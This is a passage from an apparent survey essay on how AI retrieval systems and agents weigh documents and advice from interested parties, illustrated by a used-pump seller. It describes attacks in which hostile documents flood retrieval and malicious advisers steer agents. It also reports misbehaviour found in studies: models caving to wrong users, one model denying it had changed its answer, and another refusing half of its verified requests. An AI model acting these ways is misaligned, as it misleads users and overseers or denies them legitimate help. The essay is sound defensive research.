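Some later systems also use search rank as a sign of reliability. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) checks the separate answers for contradictions and keeps the largest group of documents that don't contradict each other. If two groups are the same size, it prefers the one with the higher-ranked documents, so a 5-to-5 tie would go to the side with the top search result. *RADAR* (2026) similarly favours documents that are close to the consensus and highly ranked. Using rank helps if the search engine ranks pages well, but optimisation firms try to raise their clients' rank. Xiang and colleagues chose not to rely on rank because attackers can manipulate it.

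### Removing documents that look too similar

An attacker who wants to win a vote needs several documents, and those documents may resemble each other. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses this resemblance to identify them. It turns each retrieved document into an embedding and divides the documents into two clusters. If the documents in one cluster are unusually close in meaning and share many words, it removes them.

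A second stage draws on the model's memory. The model writes down what it already knows about the question, compares this with the remaining documents, discards whatever seems malicious or irrelevant, and answers from the source it considers more reliable. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B gave the attacker's answer to questions from a standard set:

| Hostile share of retrieved documents | Ordinary RAG | Clustering only | Clustering and memory |
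|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73% | 50% | 9% |
| 40% | 93% | 2% | 1% |
| 60% | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| 80% | 98% | 19% | 1% |
| 100% | 98% | 6% | 2% |

The top row covers a single hostile document. Clustering helps much less there because one document can't form a group, so the defense depends mostly on the second stage.

The second stage depends heavily on the questions being about public facts. When every retrieved document was hostile, the full system still answered 83% of the questions correctly, almost certainly from memory. Another model, Mistral Nemo, was 64% to 68% accurate when Zhou and colleagues used more varied hostile documents, slightly below the 70% it would have scored with no documents. The defence therefore protected the model from the documents, but the model got no benefit from them.

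Checking documents against the model's memory can't work for the pump, because the model has no memory of the pump's bearings. Such a check could also reject true news, such as a recall notice from last week. Hwang and colleagues object to an earlier method of this kind, arguing that people use retrieval precisely because the model's own knowledge is limited.

The clustering stage assumes that hostile documents resemble each other more than honest ones do. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) makes the same assumption when it removes documents that lie too close to the centre of a cluster. This is plausible for documents that one program generated to push one false answer, but five dealers who write their own sales pages needn't sound more alike than five honest reviewers. Honest documents can also be very similar. Six monthly reports from an independent laboratory, all on the same form, might differ only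 in the date and the readings, and the filter might remove them while keeping the seller's brochure.

### Systems that look for contradictions

Newer systems try to detect disagreements between documents and handle each kind differently. *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts disagreements into three types. If documents disagree because one is older, the system gives priority to the newer one. If they express different opinions, it presents both with their sources. If they contradict each other on a fact, it has a language model score each document for authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency, and uses the one with the best combined score. It gives more weight to the criteria on which the documents differ more, and in practice authority and recency counted most.

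Wang and colleagues' system correctly answered 68.9% of questions from ConflictQA, a set of conflicts, compared with 63.1% for the best alternative. They tested this more carefully than most. All the systems used the same documents and the same model to write answers, and people agreed with the automatic grader on 85% of a sample. Wang and colleagues also suspected that the grader might score their system's answers higher for being annotated, so they removed the annotations and estimated that an improvement of at least three points remained.

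None of the five scores measures what an author stands to gain. A manufacturer's new technical bulletin about its own pump could score highly on authority, recency, relevance and specificity. It could also score highly on consistency if dealers have copied it. Wang and colleagues warn that the consistency score may favour a mistaken majority, but leaving it out made the system choose the right document 2.1% less often.

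A system can also report a disagreement without choosing a winner. Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, give each passage a total belief of 1, divided between the possible answers and an unassigned share that represents uncertainty. Suppose one passage puts 0.8 on "sound", another puts 0.8 on "faulty", and each leaves 0.2 unassigned. Multiplying them gives

- 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for the contradiction
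- 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for "sound", and the same for "faulty"
- 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for neither

An older rule discards the contradiction and scales up the rest, leaving only 0.11 unassigned. At its strongest setting, EVIDENTIALRAG instead adds the contradiction to the unassigned share, raising it to 0.68. Depending on the final uncertainty, the model answers directly, explains the disagreement or declines to answer. Hossain and colleagues estimate that this reduced the share of hallucinated answers on ambiguous questions from 45.3% to 34.8%.

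If the documents agree, this method has nothing to detect. If five passages from the seller each assign 0.8 to "sound", combining them leaves 0.2⁵, or about 0.0003, unassigned. The system would rate the pump as almost certainly sound, although all its evidence comes from one seller.

Most tests of these systems use public facts, so a model may do well by remembering the answer. In *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026) built a test that avoids this and is much closer to the pump buyer's situation. It uses 568 invented facts about companies, such as how much a grocery chain had reduced its food waste. For each fact, they gave the model a correct document along with false, outdated and irrelevant ones.

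One method asks the model whether each document contains enough information to answer the question. As the model writes, the method favours documents that seem sufficient and make the next word clear. It did better on average than the methods it was compared with, and improved most on invented facts. But a seller's report that says the pump is sound contains everything needed to answer the buyer's question, so it would score well. The false documents in the test also contained hints of uncertainty, such as tentative phrasing, as cues for the model, and a seller has no reason to include these.

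### Removing false documents, or every interested one

Some systems judge documents by whether their claims are true. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Conflict*, trained a program on facts from Wikidata, a public database, to separate statements that agree with a fact from those that contradict it. This improved detection of contradictions, but it wouldn't expose a seller who runs 20 tests and shares only five genuine passing results. Each report is true, and no database lists the other 15. Wu and Saxena found signs of the same weakness when they tested a fact-checker on one-sided passages. Choosing documents by the side they take addresses one-sidedness only if the collection includes some from the other side.

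A stricter rule would exclude every document whose author has an interest in the answer. It would remove the seller's praise, which is of little use to the buyer, but also his admissions of faults, which are much better evidence.

The rule also removes facts that only insiders know. The manufacturer may be the only source for the pump's permitted vibration level or the serial numbers affected by a recall. It has little reason to misstate the serial numbers, and by issuing a recall it admits a problem. Without the manufacturer's documents, an independent inspector's vibration reading might be impossible to interpret.

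A better filter would judge individual statements, discarding the seller's praise but keeping his admissions and any facts he has no reason to mislead the buyer about. To do this, the system needs to know who wrote each document, which answer that author wants the buyer to believe, and whether the statement supports that answer. A classifier can already label the side a document takes, as in Yang and colleagues' quota, but none of the systems in this section compares that label with the author's interest.

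Even this filter would have weaknesses. It would let through a fake admission that a rival published in the seller's name, as well as any minor concession that the seller made to appear candid. It would also treat the seller's praise as neutral evidence if he hid his authorship.

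## Can a model be made to weigh an author's motives?

A filter that removes only a seller's self-serving claims must infer the seller's motives. The model that writes the answer could do this, but in Wu and colleagues' test with advertisements, a one-sentence reminder to consider a YouTube channel's incentives helped only a little. Newer experiments try stronger measures, mostly on agents, which are models that can also take actions such as following links.

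### Advice that models can tell is bad

*Under the Influence* describes tests of six models from 2026: Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8. The models did three kinds of task:

- finding a safe download of a video game among real websites, some of which carried viruses (four tasks)
- picking the best of four online listings for the same kind of item, one of them a real scam (ten tasks)
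- picking the one proposed code change out of four that would safely fix a security flaw (ten tasks)

The models worked either alone or with an adviser, played by GPT-5, that wrote a sentence or two before each move. The researchers gave the adviser the best choice and told it either to recommend that choice or to steer the model away from it. In both cases, the adviser had to give reasons rather than just ask for trust. The model was told that the suggestion came from another player, but not what that player's motive was.

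| Task | Success with no adviser | With a helpful adviser | With a malicious adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe download | 79.2% | 83.3% | 29.2% |
| Online listings | 67.8% | 91.7% | 21.7% |
| Code changes | 66.7% | 98.3% | 40.8% |
| Average | 71.2% | 91.1% | 30.6% |

Malicious advice cut success by 40.6 percentage points on average. Models that did better on their own were not reliably better at resisting it. Claude Opus 4.8's success rate fell from 75% to zero on the downloads, but only from 70% to 60% on the code changes.

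The researchers also asked the models to rate each advised action from −1 (completely against the goal) to +1 (the best possible step). The average was −0.47 for malicious advice and +0.54 for helpful advice. They conclude that the models could evaluate the advice but trusted it instead.

That is plausible, but a model may have rated some bad suggestions highly, which the averages would not show. Claude's average rating for malicious advice was only −0.17, so it probably found some of that advice acceptable. Some of the difference may also arise because the rating question made the models evaluate the advice, whereas the task instructions told them to reply with only a letter or a number.

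There are only four download tasks, so a single task changes a model's score by 25 points. This makes comparisons between models rough, but the overall drop is too large and consistent to be due to chance.

Advice about actions also differs from a document. An adviser recommends a step directly to the model, while an inspection report describes a pump for anyone who reads it. The models could also compare the advice with the listings or code in front of them, whereas a model with only the seller's report can't check it against the pump.

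### The vigilance harness, step by step

A harness is software around a model that controls what the model sees and what happens to its replies. The researchers built one that keeps the adviser's arguments away from the model's own decision. It sends three queries, each in a separate context:

1. The first query shows the model the advice and asks which action it recommends, such as "buy listing C".
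2. The second shows the model that action without the adviser's arguments and asks for a rating v, from −1 to +1.
3. The third shows neither the advice nor the rating, and asks the model what it would do.

The harness then updates λ, its trust in the adviser, which runs from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.5. It treats (1 + v)/2 as the probability that a benevolent adviser would give this advice and (1 − v)/2 as the probability that a malicious one would. Bayes' rule, the same rule as in the earlier pump calculations, gives a new probability P that the adviser is benevolent:

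P = λ(1 + v) / [λ(1 + v) + (1 − λ)(1 − v)]

The harness moves only part of the way from λ to P:

λ<sub>new</sub> = λ + α|v|(P − λ)

The experiments used a step size α of 0.5. If λ is 0.5 and the model rates the advised action −0.5, then P is 0.25 and the new trust is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.25 − 0.5) = 0.4375. Because the change is multiplied by |v|, ratings near zero hardly affect the harness's trust.

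Finally, the harness compares λ with τ, an estimate of how often the model succeeds by itself. If the model and the adviser choose differently, the harness takes the model's choice when τ is larger and the adviser's when λ is larger. With τ at 0.7 and λ at 0.4375, it keeps the model's choice.

The harness gets no feedback on whether the advice worked. Its trust in the adviser depends entirely on the model's ratings, so it fails when those ratings are inaccurate. In a fourth set of tasks, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the models were worse at spotting bad moves, and a simple warning protected them better than the harness did.

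### What the defences cost when the advice is good

The researchers compared the harness with a warning prompt. It told the model that the recommendation could be helpful or manipulative, and that the model should follow it only if it believed the recommendation was correct. These are the average success rates:

| Defence | Malicious adviser | Helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6% | 91.1% |
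| Warning prompt | 48.7% | 75.5% |
| Harness | 66.9% | 73.9% |

When the advice was malicious, the harness improved results by 36.4 points and the warning by 18.1. When the advice was helpful, the harness lowered them by 17.2 points and the warning by 15.6. The harness therefore gave twice the protection with a similar loss, though it also made the models write more text. On the code changes, the harness improved results by 22.5 points and the warning by only 0.8.

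A model that ignored every adviser would score 71.2% in both columns, about the same as the harness's average of 70.4% across the two.

This follows from the formulas, in which one favourable rating raises trust from 0.5 to 0.5 + v²/4. Trust then exceeds a τ of 0.7 only if the model rates the advised action at about 0.9 or higher. Good advice about listings received an average rating of only 0.65, which raises trust to 0.60, so the harness would usually keep the model's own choice. Good advice about code averaged 0.92, which raises trust to 0.71, just above the models' average success rate on those tasks. With a helpful adviser, the harness did clearly better on those tasks than the models did alone (83.3% against 66.7%).

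The best policy depends on how much of the advice is malicious. If these averages held elsewhere, having no defence would give the highest success rate when less than about 32% of advice was malicious, the harness would be best between about 32% and 39%, and ignoring all advice would be best above that. The task sets are too small to make these exact thresholds reliable, but a designer would still need some idea of how common malicious advice is before choosing a defence.

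The choice of τ also matters. With τ fixed at 0.2, success under malicious advice fell to 1.4%. One update can't lower trust from 0.5 to below 0.25, so the harness followed the first suggestion however bad it was.

### Discrimination or plain reluctance?

A model can resist bad advice because it recognises that the advice is bad or because it distrusts all advice, and a test that contains only bad advice can't distinguish the two. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) measures them separately in seven models.

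The researchers first asked each model about 1,860 questions on subjects such as law, health and mathematics. For each model, they kept up to 150 questions that it consistently got right and up to 150 that it consistently got wrong. A simulated user then pressed for a different answer, which was false in the first group and true in the second, using the same wording in both. In some conversations the user just disagreed or kept repeating the answer, and in others the user claimed expertise or cited a textbook without reporting what it said.

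Let H be the share of cases in which the model gives in when the user is right, and F the share when the user is wrong. Two numbers from signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no decisions, then describe the model:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The first number, d′, measures how well the model discriminates between right and wrong users, and is zero if it gives in to both equally often. The second, c, measures the model's reluctance to give in, and is positive if the model is hard to persuade and negative if it gives in easily.

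When the user claimed expertise, GPT-6 Luna gave in 60.8% of the time if the user was right and 6.7% if the user was wrong, so d′ is about 0.27 + 1.50 ≈ 1.8. Basta and colleagues also tried an "evidence" prompt. It told models to treat insistence or claimed expertise as a reason to check the answer again, and to change it only if the new check or a specific argument supported the change. The table shows how three models responded to claimed expertise:

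| Model and prompt | Gave in to a wrong user | Gave in to a right user | Discrimination d′ | Reluctance c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, ordinary | 6.7% | 60.8% | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna, evidence | 0.7% | 31.9% | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, ordinary | 97.3% | 98.6% | 0.2 | −2.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, evidence | 10.7% | 38.0% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Ministral 3 3B, ordinary | 62.0% | 87.6% | 0.8 | −0.7 |
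| Ministral 3 3B, evidence | 78.0% | 86.7% | 0.3 | −0.9 |

The prompt mostly made GPT-6 Luna more resistant to correction. The model accepted nine tenths fewer wrong corrections, but it also accepted only about half as many valid ones, and its ability to tell the two apart hardly changed. A test with only wrong users would have missed the drop in valid corrections accepted.

Llama gave in to almost everyone with the ordinary prompt, so its d′ for that prompt is unreliable. The evidence prompt improved its discrimination, but most of that gain disappeared when compared with a simple warning not to just agree with the user. Only the gain against cited textbooks remained. The small Ministral model gave in to wrong users more often with the evidence prompt than before.

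Of these pressures, citing a source is the most like supplying a document. Compared with plain disagreement, citations made five of the seven models more likely to give in, and four of the seven worse at telling users who were right from users who were wrong. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave in to 97% of the users who cited an invented textbook and 93% of those who cited a real one. This is especially poor because the books were real only when the user was right, so recognising a famous title would have helped. More forceful wording made little difference, and the two GPT-6 models gave in less often in response to it.

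Models did much better when they had a clear rule and a fact to apply it to. In a second experiment, they acted as customer-support agents who could change an account's email address only if the system reported that the customer had passed verification. Five models never broke the rule, each across 960 conversations without valid verification. Two of them were Llama and DeepSeek, which had easily given up correct answers earlier. But the rule depended on a report that the models were instructed to trust over anything the customer said, and the seller's file contains nothing comparable.

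A defence needs to be measured both on how often the model acts without verification and on how often it refuses verified requests. Ministral 3 8B changed the address without verification in only 1.3% of cases, but it also refused 50.4% of verified requests.

A model that distrusts everything a pump's seller writes would pass any test made up only of false praise, but it would also ignore him when he admits that the bearings are worn. A fair test would therefore also include honest praise and admissions from the same sellers, and count how often the model wrongly dismisses them.

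Basta and colleagues' own test is limited because the questions in the two groups may differ in difficulty, and a user who argues in a conversation differs from an author whose page turns up in a search. They also asked each model afterwards whether the user had changed its answer. Most models that had given in to a wrong user acknowledged it, but Ministral 3 8B denied it in 30.5% of such cases. The human coders often disagreed on how to classify these explanations, so the figure is uncertain. A harness at least records the rating behind each decision.

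### Adapting the harness to the pump records

The harness could probably help with documents too, but not in its original form. When only the seller knows a fact, the model is unlikely to find the answer alone, so an accurate τ would be low. The results with τ at 0.2 suggest that the harness would then defer to the seller.

It would also reward the seller for making a plausible claim. Suppose 90% of pumps of this type are sound, and the model therefore gives the claim "this pump is sound" a rating of 0.8. Trust in him rises from 0.50 to 0.66, even though he would have written the same thing about a faulty pump.

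A version for documents could replace the rating of an action with a judgement about the author. This is a proposal and not a tested method:

1. **Answer without the seller's text.** The model estimates the probability that the pump is sound from its make, its age and any independent documents. Say it answers 0.5.
2. **Extract the claims.** A separate query turns the seller's report into a plain list, with the author's name and the way each fact was measured. "Minor seepage" becomes "the seal leaks".
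3. **Assess each claim apart from its rhetoric.** Another query shows the model the claim, the author and the author's interest, but not the report. It asks how likely this author would be to make the claim if it were true, and how likely if it were false.
4. **Combine the results.** Ordinary code multiplies the odds from the first step by the ratio from the third.

With the figures from the earlier example, the seller's praise would leave the probability that the pump is sound at 0.52, while an admission of a fault would raise the probability of one to 0.83. The original harness assigns each adviser a single level of trust, so it couldn't treat the two statements differently when they arrive together.

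The third step is the weakest. Igoe and colleagues found that the probabilities stated by two frontier models were badly off even for biological evidence, where no motives were involved. If the model estimated that this seller would praise half of his faulty pumps instead of 90%, the result would be 0.66 instead of 0.52.

The second step could fail as well. Yun and colleagues found that models retained spin when they rewrote medical abstracts in plain language, so this step might keep some of the seller's slant. It might also drop an important qualification, such as a note that nobody checked the seal while the pump was running. And if the seller sends only his passing tests, the third query would also have to account for the results he left out.

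### What developers' written rules ask

AI companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and the clearest rules in them about outside text concern commands. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that the company's models should follow a chain of command, which includes applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the output of tools, such as a web search, has no authority, so a model shouldn't follow an instruction in a retrieved page to recommend a certain pump.

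*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar rule for Anthropic's models. Claude should treat instructions it finds in documents, search results and tool outputs as information, not as orders.

These rules address hidden instructions, not misleading claims. Calling a page "information" doesn't settle how much a model should trust it when its author wants to sell something.

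OpenAI revised its rules in August 2026 to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). The change could matter to a buyer who asks what price is fair "since the pump passed an independent inspection", when the only inspection was the seller's.

A larger revision followed in October 2026. The announcement, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), lists five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. "Faithfulness" here refers to what people want, not to agreement with a document. Honesty and transparency seem to favour telling the buyer that all the evidence comes from the seller, but a model must first identify this as relevant.

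A written rule is also only a goal. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) call the Model Spec a "north star" and write that OpenAI is still bringing its systems closer to it. Experiments with both honest and dishonest sources would be better evidence than a written rule of how a model treats them.

### Training for source judgement

Training may be part of the cause. *Under the Influence* suggests that models became too trusting because developers trained them on human feedback, which rewards replies that satisfy users and can make models too agreeable. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

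Training might also help. Basta and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal that trains models to balance resisting persuasion with accepting it. This is the right goal, because training only for resistance would encourage stubbornness. But Basta and colleagues object that such work reports separately how often a model gives in when it should and how often it gives in when it shouldn't, and a model that gives in less often lowers both rates.

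Schuster and colleagues' retraining against repeated claims had a similar side effect, since it also weakened the model's preference for a government source.

A training set for the pump problem would need reports from sellers of both sound and faulty pumps, including some that admit faults, along with reports from neutral inspectors. The trainer could then compare the model's stated probability that each pump is sound with the pump's actual condition, using a common score such as squared error, where lower is better. In the earlier example, 52% of the pumps that the seller praises are sound. A model that answers 0.52 after every favourable report gets an average error of 0.25. One that always answers 0.90, as if the seller were honest, gets 0.39, and one that always answers 0.10, as if he were lying, gets 0.43.

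Finding out the truth would be the expensive part, because someone without a stake in the sale would have to take apart many pumps after their sellers had described them.

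## What can be said when the interested party holds the only records?

Many used pumps have no independent records. The seller ran the tests, wrote the log and kept the file, and nobody outside the company has opened the casing. A model therefore can't find an independent account by searching.

Ignoring the seller's file would throw away whatever evidence it contains. The committee that drafted the US evidence rules considered a similar choice and, in notes printed in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2013), called it "folly" to refuse all imperfect evidence when the alternative is none. Courts, auditors and historians all have to use records written by interested parties, and their ways of telling better records from worse ones apply fairly well to the file.

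### Records for running a business and records for winning a case

US courts normally exclude hearsay, meaning a statement that someone made outside the trial and that a party now offers as proof of what it asserts. A maintenance log is hearsay. But Rule 803(6), in U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence*, makes an exception for a record that meets five conditions:

- Someone with knowledge made it, or supplied its contents, at or near the time.
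- The organisation kept it in the course of a regular activity.
- Making such records was a regular practice of that activity.
- A qualified witness or a certificate confirms all this.
- The opposing party doesn't show that the source, method or circumstances make it untrustworthy.

The drafters' notes in Justia's *Rules of Evidence* list the usual reasons for trusting business records. Staff check them systematically, regular record-keeping builds precise habits, employees have a duty to be accurate, and the business relies on the records. The last reason matters most for the pump. An operator who writes down false vibration readings may miss a failing bearing and lose a day's production. A plant still using its pump therefore has a reason to record vibration accurately, but it loses that reason once it decides to sell the pump.

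The leading case on the limits of this trust is *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943). An accident at a Massachusetts railway crossing on the night of 25 December 1940 injured Hoffman and killed his wife. He sued, and the jury had to decide whether the crew had failed to ring the bell, blow the whistle or light the front of the train. The engineer had given a signed statement to a railway manager and a state official two days after the accident, but he died before the trial. The railway offered his statement as a business record, arguing that it took such statements regularly.

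The U.S. Supreme Court agreed with the lower courts that the statement was inadmissible. The appeals court had called it "dripping with motivations to misrepresent". The Supreme Court reasoned that, unlike payrolls or bills of lading, the statement was useful mainly "in litigating, not in railroading". If being made routinely were enough to make a record admissible, any company could routinely record its own version of accidents and then use those records in court.

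Judge Clark, dissenting in the appeal court, objected that a court could exclude almost any grocer's account book on the same ground. A grocer does gain by overstating what his customers owe, but he also needs the book to run his shop, and the customers can dispute their bills. According to the notes in Justia, courts had not traditionally excluded records for being self-serving. The drafters therefore chose to admit routine records generally and let judges exclude untrustworthy ones.

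The purpose of a record can matter more than how soon someone wrote it. In OpenJurist's *United States v. New York Foreign Trade Zone Operators Inc*, a seaman fell on an icy pier, and his superior wrote an accident report the next day because the law required one. The drafters cite this case to show that the legal duty resolved doubts about motive, since the report had a purpose other than the lawsuit that followed. In Harvard Wiki's *Accident Reports*, a teaching exercise, two drivers write reports within three hours of a collision, and each blames the other for running a red light. One of them used his employer's standard form, but neither the form nor how soon they wrote the reports shows which driver is right.

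A record's age can be misleading too. Courts have long admitted some very old documents, partly because they were written before the present dispute began. *Rule Changes Make It Easier to Authenticate ESI* (2018) mocks the former cut-off of 20 years, which implied that a document became trustworthy as soon as it reached that age. For the pump, what matters is whether the seller made the record before he had a reason to impress buyers, and a sales brochure fails that test even if it dates from 1995.

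It also matters who produces the document. The drafters describe two cases about doctors' reports on injured people. One court excluded a report offered by the side that had commissioned it, and another admitted a report offered by the opposing side. The side that paid for a report will usually produce it only if it is favourable. The same applies to a report that the seller commissioned and put in the file.

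Finally, recording a statement accurately doesn't make the statement itself more reliable. Most courts exclude a bystander's account from a police report, even if the officer wrote it down accurately, because the bystander, unlike the officer, wasn't doing a regular job. Likewise, the pump log's entry "operator reports no leak" is only as reliable as the operator.

These rules govern what a jury may hear, whereas a model has to determine how much each record should change its estimate. In court, lawyers can also question witnesses instead of relying on records, which the model cannot do. The Supreme Court worried that a broad exception would let companies avoid cross-examination.

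### How auditors treat a client's own papers

A company's auditors get much of their evidence from the company, which wants them to approve its accounts. According to ICPAK's *Audit Evidence*, a manual from Kenya's accountancy institute, evidence from independent outsiders is more reliable than the company's own. Internal information is more reliable when the company has effective controls, and written evidence is more reliable than oral. Ciferi's *ISA 500 Audit Evidence Guide*, named after the international standard for this work, also ranks what auditors work out themselves above what the company gives them.

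Ciferi notes that this ranking has important exceptions. An outsider who has never seen the pump can't help, even if independent, and an outsider whom the client pays may not be independent. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 500, Audit Evidence*, the British edition of the standard, has separate guidance on the competence and objectivity of an expert working for management. An inspection firm that the seller hired belongs in this category.

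The Irish edition, IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 500* (2023), counts information as coming from an external source only if it is suitable for a broad range of users. The manufacturer's published vibration limits would qualify, because thousands of plants use them. A letter praising this particular pump would not, and the manufacturer may have written it as a favour to a good customer.

Auditors also match each piece of evidence to a specific claim. As ICPAK explains, proof that a company's inventory exists is no substitute for proof of its value. Similarly, the seller's file may prove the pump's age, ownership and serial number but contain nothing reliable about the bearings. A model that assessed the file as a whole could treat it as thorough just because it is long.

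A model with only the file can point out which entries an outsider could confirm. If the log mentions new bearings, for example, the firm that supplied them should have a record of the sale. The model can't write to the seller's suppliers itself, as an auditor might.

### What a source reveals by accident

In *The Historian's Craft*, the French historian Marc Bloch distinguished between accounts that people wrote to inform readers and traces that they left without meaning to. He trusted the unintended evidence more. He observed that medieval lives of saints are often useless as biography but reveal a great deal about how people lived and thought in the writers' own time. Bloch knew that unintended evidence could also be wrong or forged, but its makers hadn't aimed it at later historians.

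Invoices for spare parts are evidence of this kind. Suppose the seller's file shows that the plant bought four sets of bearings for the pump in a year, when one set should last several years. Nobody wrote those invoices to describe the pump's condition, but they suggest that something was destroying its bearings. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a bulk order for several pumps, so the invoices are a reason to question the seller but don't prove that the pump was faulty.

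This evidence is useful only while sellers overlook it. A seller who expects a model to read the invoices can leave them out.

### Questions to ask about each record

Together, these practices suggest that a model should ask four things about every record in the file. Why and when did someone make it? Could anyone have caught an error? What related records should exist but are missing? And what does it admit, or reveal by accident? The table applies these questions to an invented file:

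| Document | Purpose and date | Who could have caught an error | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection report | Written for buyers, a week after the seller advertised the pump | Nobody before the sale | Almost nothing about the bearings |
| Weekly vibration log | Kept for planning repairs, until March | The next shift, which took its own readings | Vibration was probably normal until March |
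| Bearing invoices | Issued for payment, on each delivery | The supplier | Something may be wearing out the bearings |
| Maintenance schedule | Written to plan the year's work | The staff who followed it | Monthly seal checks should exist, but the file has none after March |

The first two documents both support the seller, but the log is stronger evidence than the inspection report. Suppose such a log shows normal vibration for 95% of sound pumps and 40% of faulty ones, since some faults don't cause vibration and some readings are careless. (These figures are invented too.) The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.40 ≈ 2.4, which raises the probability that the pump is sound from 0.50 to 0.70, whereas the seller's inspection report raised it only to 0.52.

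Missing entries need similar care. Under Rule 803(7), a party can use the absence of an entry as evidence that something didn't happen, provided that the organisation regularly recorded such things. If operators always wrote down leaks and the complete log mentions none, the seal probably didn't leak. This reasoning requires the complete log, because a seller who provides only selected pages may have withheld one that records a leak.

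A model can ask these questions only if it can see dates, authors and purposes, which some retrieval systems discard. A dishonest seller could also learn the questions and fake a routine log. That would take more work than writing one favourable report, because the seller would need to invent hundreds of plausible readings that fit the invoices and repair dates. But AI systems have made this kind of forgery much easier, so a log that looks routine isn't necessarily genuine.

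### What signatures and tamper-evident logs prove

Software can make changes to a log detectable. In a common design, a program computes a short code, called a hash, from each entry's text and the hash of the entry before it. Any change to an old entry then alters its hash and all the later ones. If someone outside the company holds a copy of a recent hash, the buyer can find out whether the seller has rewritten earlier entries. Without an outside copy, the seller could change an entry and hide it by recomputing that entry's hash and all the later ones. A digital signature shows who approved a document and that nobody has altered it since.

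Neither method shows that an entry was true when someone wrote it. If the technician copied last year's vibration reading into the log and signed it, the software will preserve a false reading. A sensor that writes directly to the log prevents such copying, but the seller may still decide where to mount the sensor and how hard to run the pump during the test.

The benefit of such a log is therefore real but limited. Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 30% chance that the seller rewrote the vibration log for the sale, in which case it is worth no more than his inspection report. The likelihood ratio of the log is then

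(0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.98) / (0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.90) ≈ 1.7

and the probability that the pump is sound is 0.64. Proof that nobody has altered the log raises this to 0.70, the figure for a genuine routine log. It can't raise it further, because the remaining doubt concerns the original readings.

A tamper-evident log can also help against selective disclosure. If the seller logged 20 tests and shows the buyer five, the buyer may be able to tell from the numbering and hashes that other entries exist. But the seller could still run tests without logging them first, then record only the passes.

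The law also separates authenticity from truth. The Advisory Committee on Rules of Evidence (2016) described amendments that let a party authenticate certain electronic information with a certificate instead of a witness. The committee considers a possible rule on deepfakes in U.S. Courts' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Under that rule, a party might have to show that a disputed item is more likely than not authentic. A genuine video would pass that test even if it showed a seller lying about his pump.

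### Three ways to answer the buyer

Even a model that weighs the file correctly can mislead the buyer by how it phrases the answer. Suppose the file contains only the inspection report, and the buyer asks whether the pump is sound. The model could answer in three ways:

1. "The pump is sound."
2. "According to the inspection report, the pump is sound."
3. "I can't tell from this file. The seller wrote the only inspection report and gains if you buy, and the file contains no raw vibration readings. An independent vibration test with the pump running under load would tell you much more."

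The first answer presents the seller's claim as fact. The second is accurate and easy to check, but the buyer has to work out who wrote the report and how much that matters. A buyer who assumes a neutral inspector wrote it would put the probability that the pump is sound at 0.90 instead of 0.52. Changing "the inspection report" to "the seller's inspection report" would help.

The third answer also helps the buyer decide what to do next. Suppose the pump costs $10,000 and is worth $14,000 if sound and $2,000 if faulty. A buyer who relies on the seller's report has a 52% chance of gaining $4,000 and a 48% chance of losing $8,000, an average loss of $1,760. A buyer who walks away gains and loses nothing. The best choice, which neither of the first two answers mentions, is to pay the neutral inspector from the earlier example $300 and buy only after a report of "sound", for an average gain of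 about $1,290.

A model can also get the third answer wrong by reporting records as missing when nobody was supposed to keep them, or by accusing an honest seller of hiding something. It should explain why it expected a missing record to exist, for example by citing the maintenance schedule, and describe the seller's interest without alleging fraud.

The answer should also depend on the circumstances. If most pumps of this type are sound, the model should mention that. Recommending a test isn't much use if it would cost more than the pump.

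### How models answer when sources disagree

Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, studied whether models answer in a form that suits the evidence. They collected 458 questions with an average of about nine search results each. Two annotators independently labelled how the results for each question related and settled their disagreements by discussion, then a third reviewed the labels. Cattan and colleagues also specified what a good answer should do for each type of relationship.

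The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode on, answered in the expected way in three tests. In the first, the ordinary test, it received only the question and the search results. In the second, it first had to name the type of conflict. In the third, the researchers told it the correct type.

| Relation between sources | Questions | Expected answer | Ordinary | Names type first | Told correct type |
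|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | State the answer directly | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 115 | Combine the partial answers | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Summarise each view neutrally | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 67 | Use the latest or correct source | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |

With the ordinary prompt, six model configurations gave the expected kind of answer between 59.4% and 68.3% of the time, although the search results supported at least 90% of their factual sentences. In one example, a model was asked when the fifth season of *Prison Break* came out and answered that it premiered on 4 April 2017 and "was released" on 30 May, with a citation for each date. The second date was wrong, but the answer was faithful to both sources, one true and one false.

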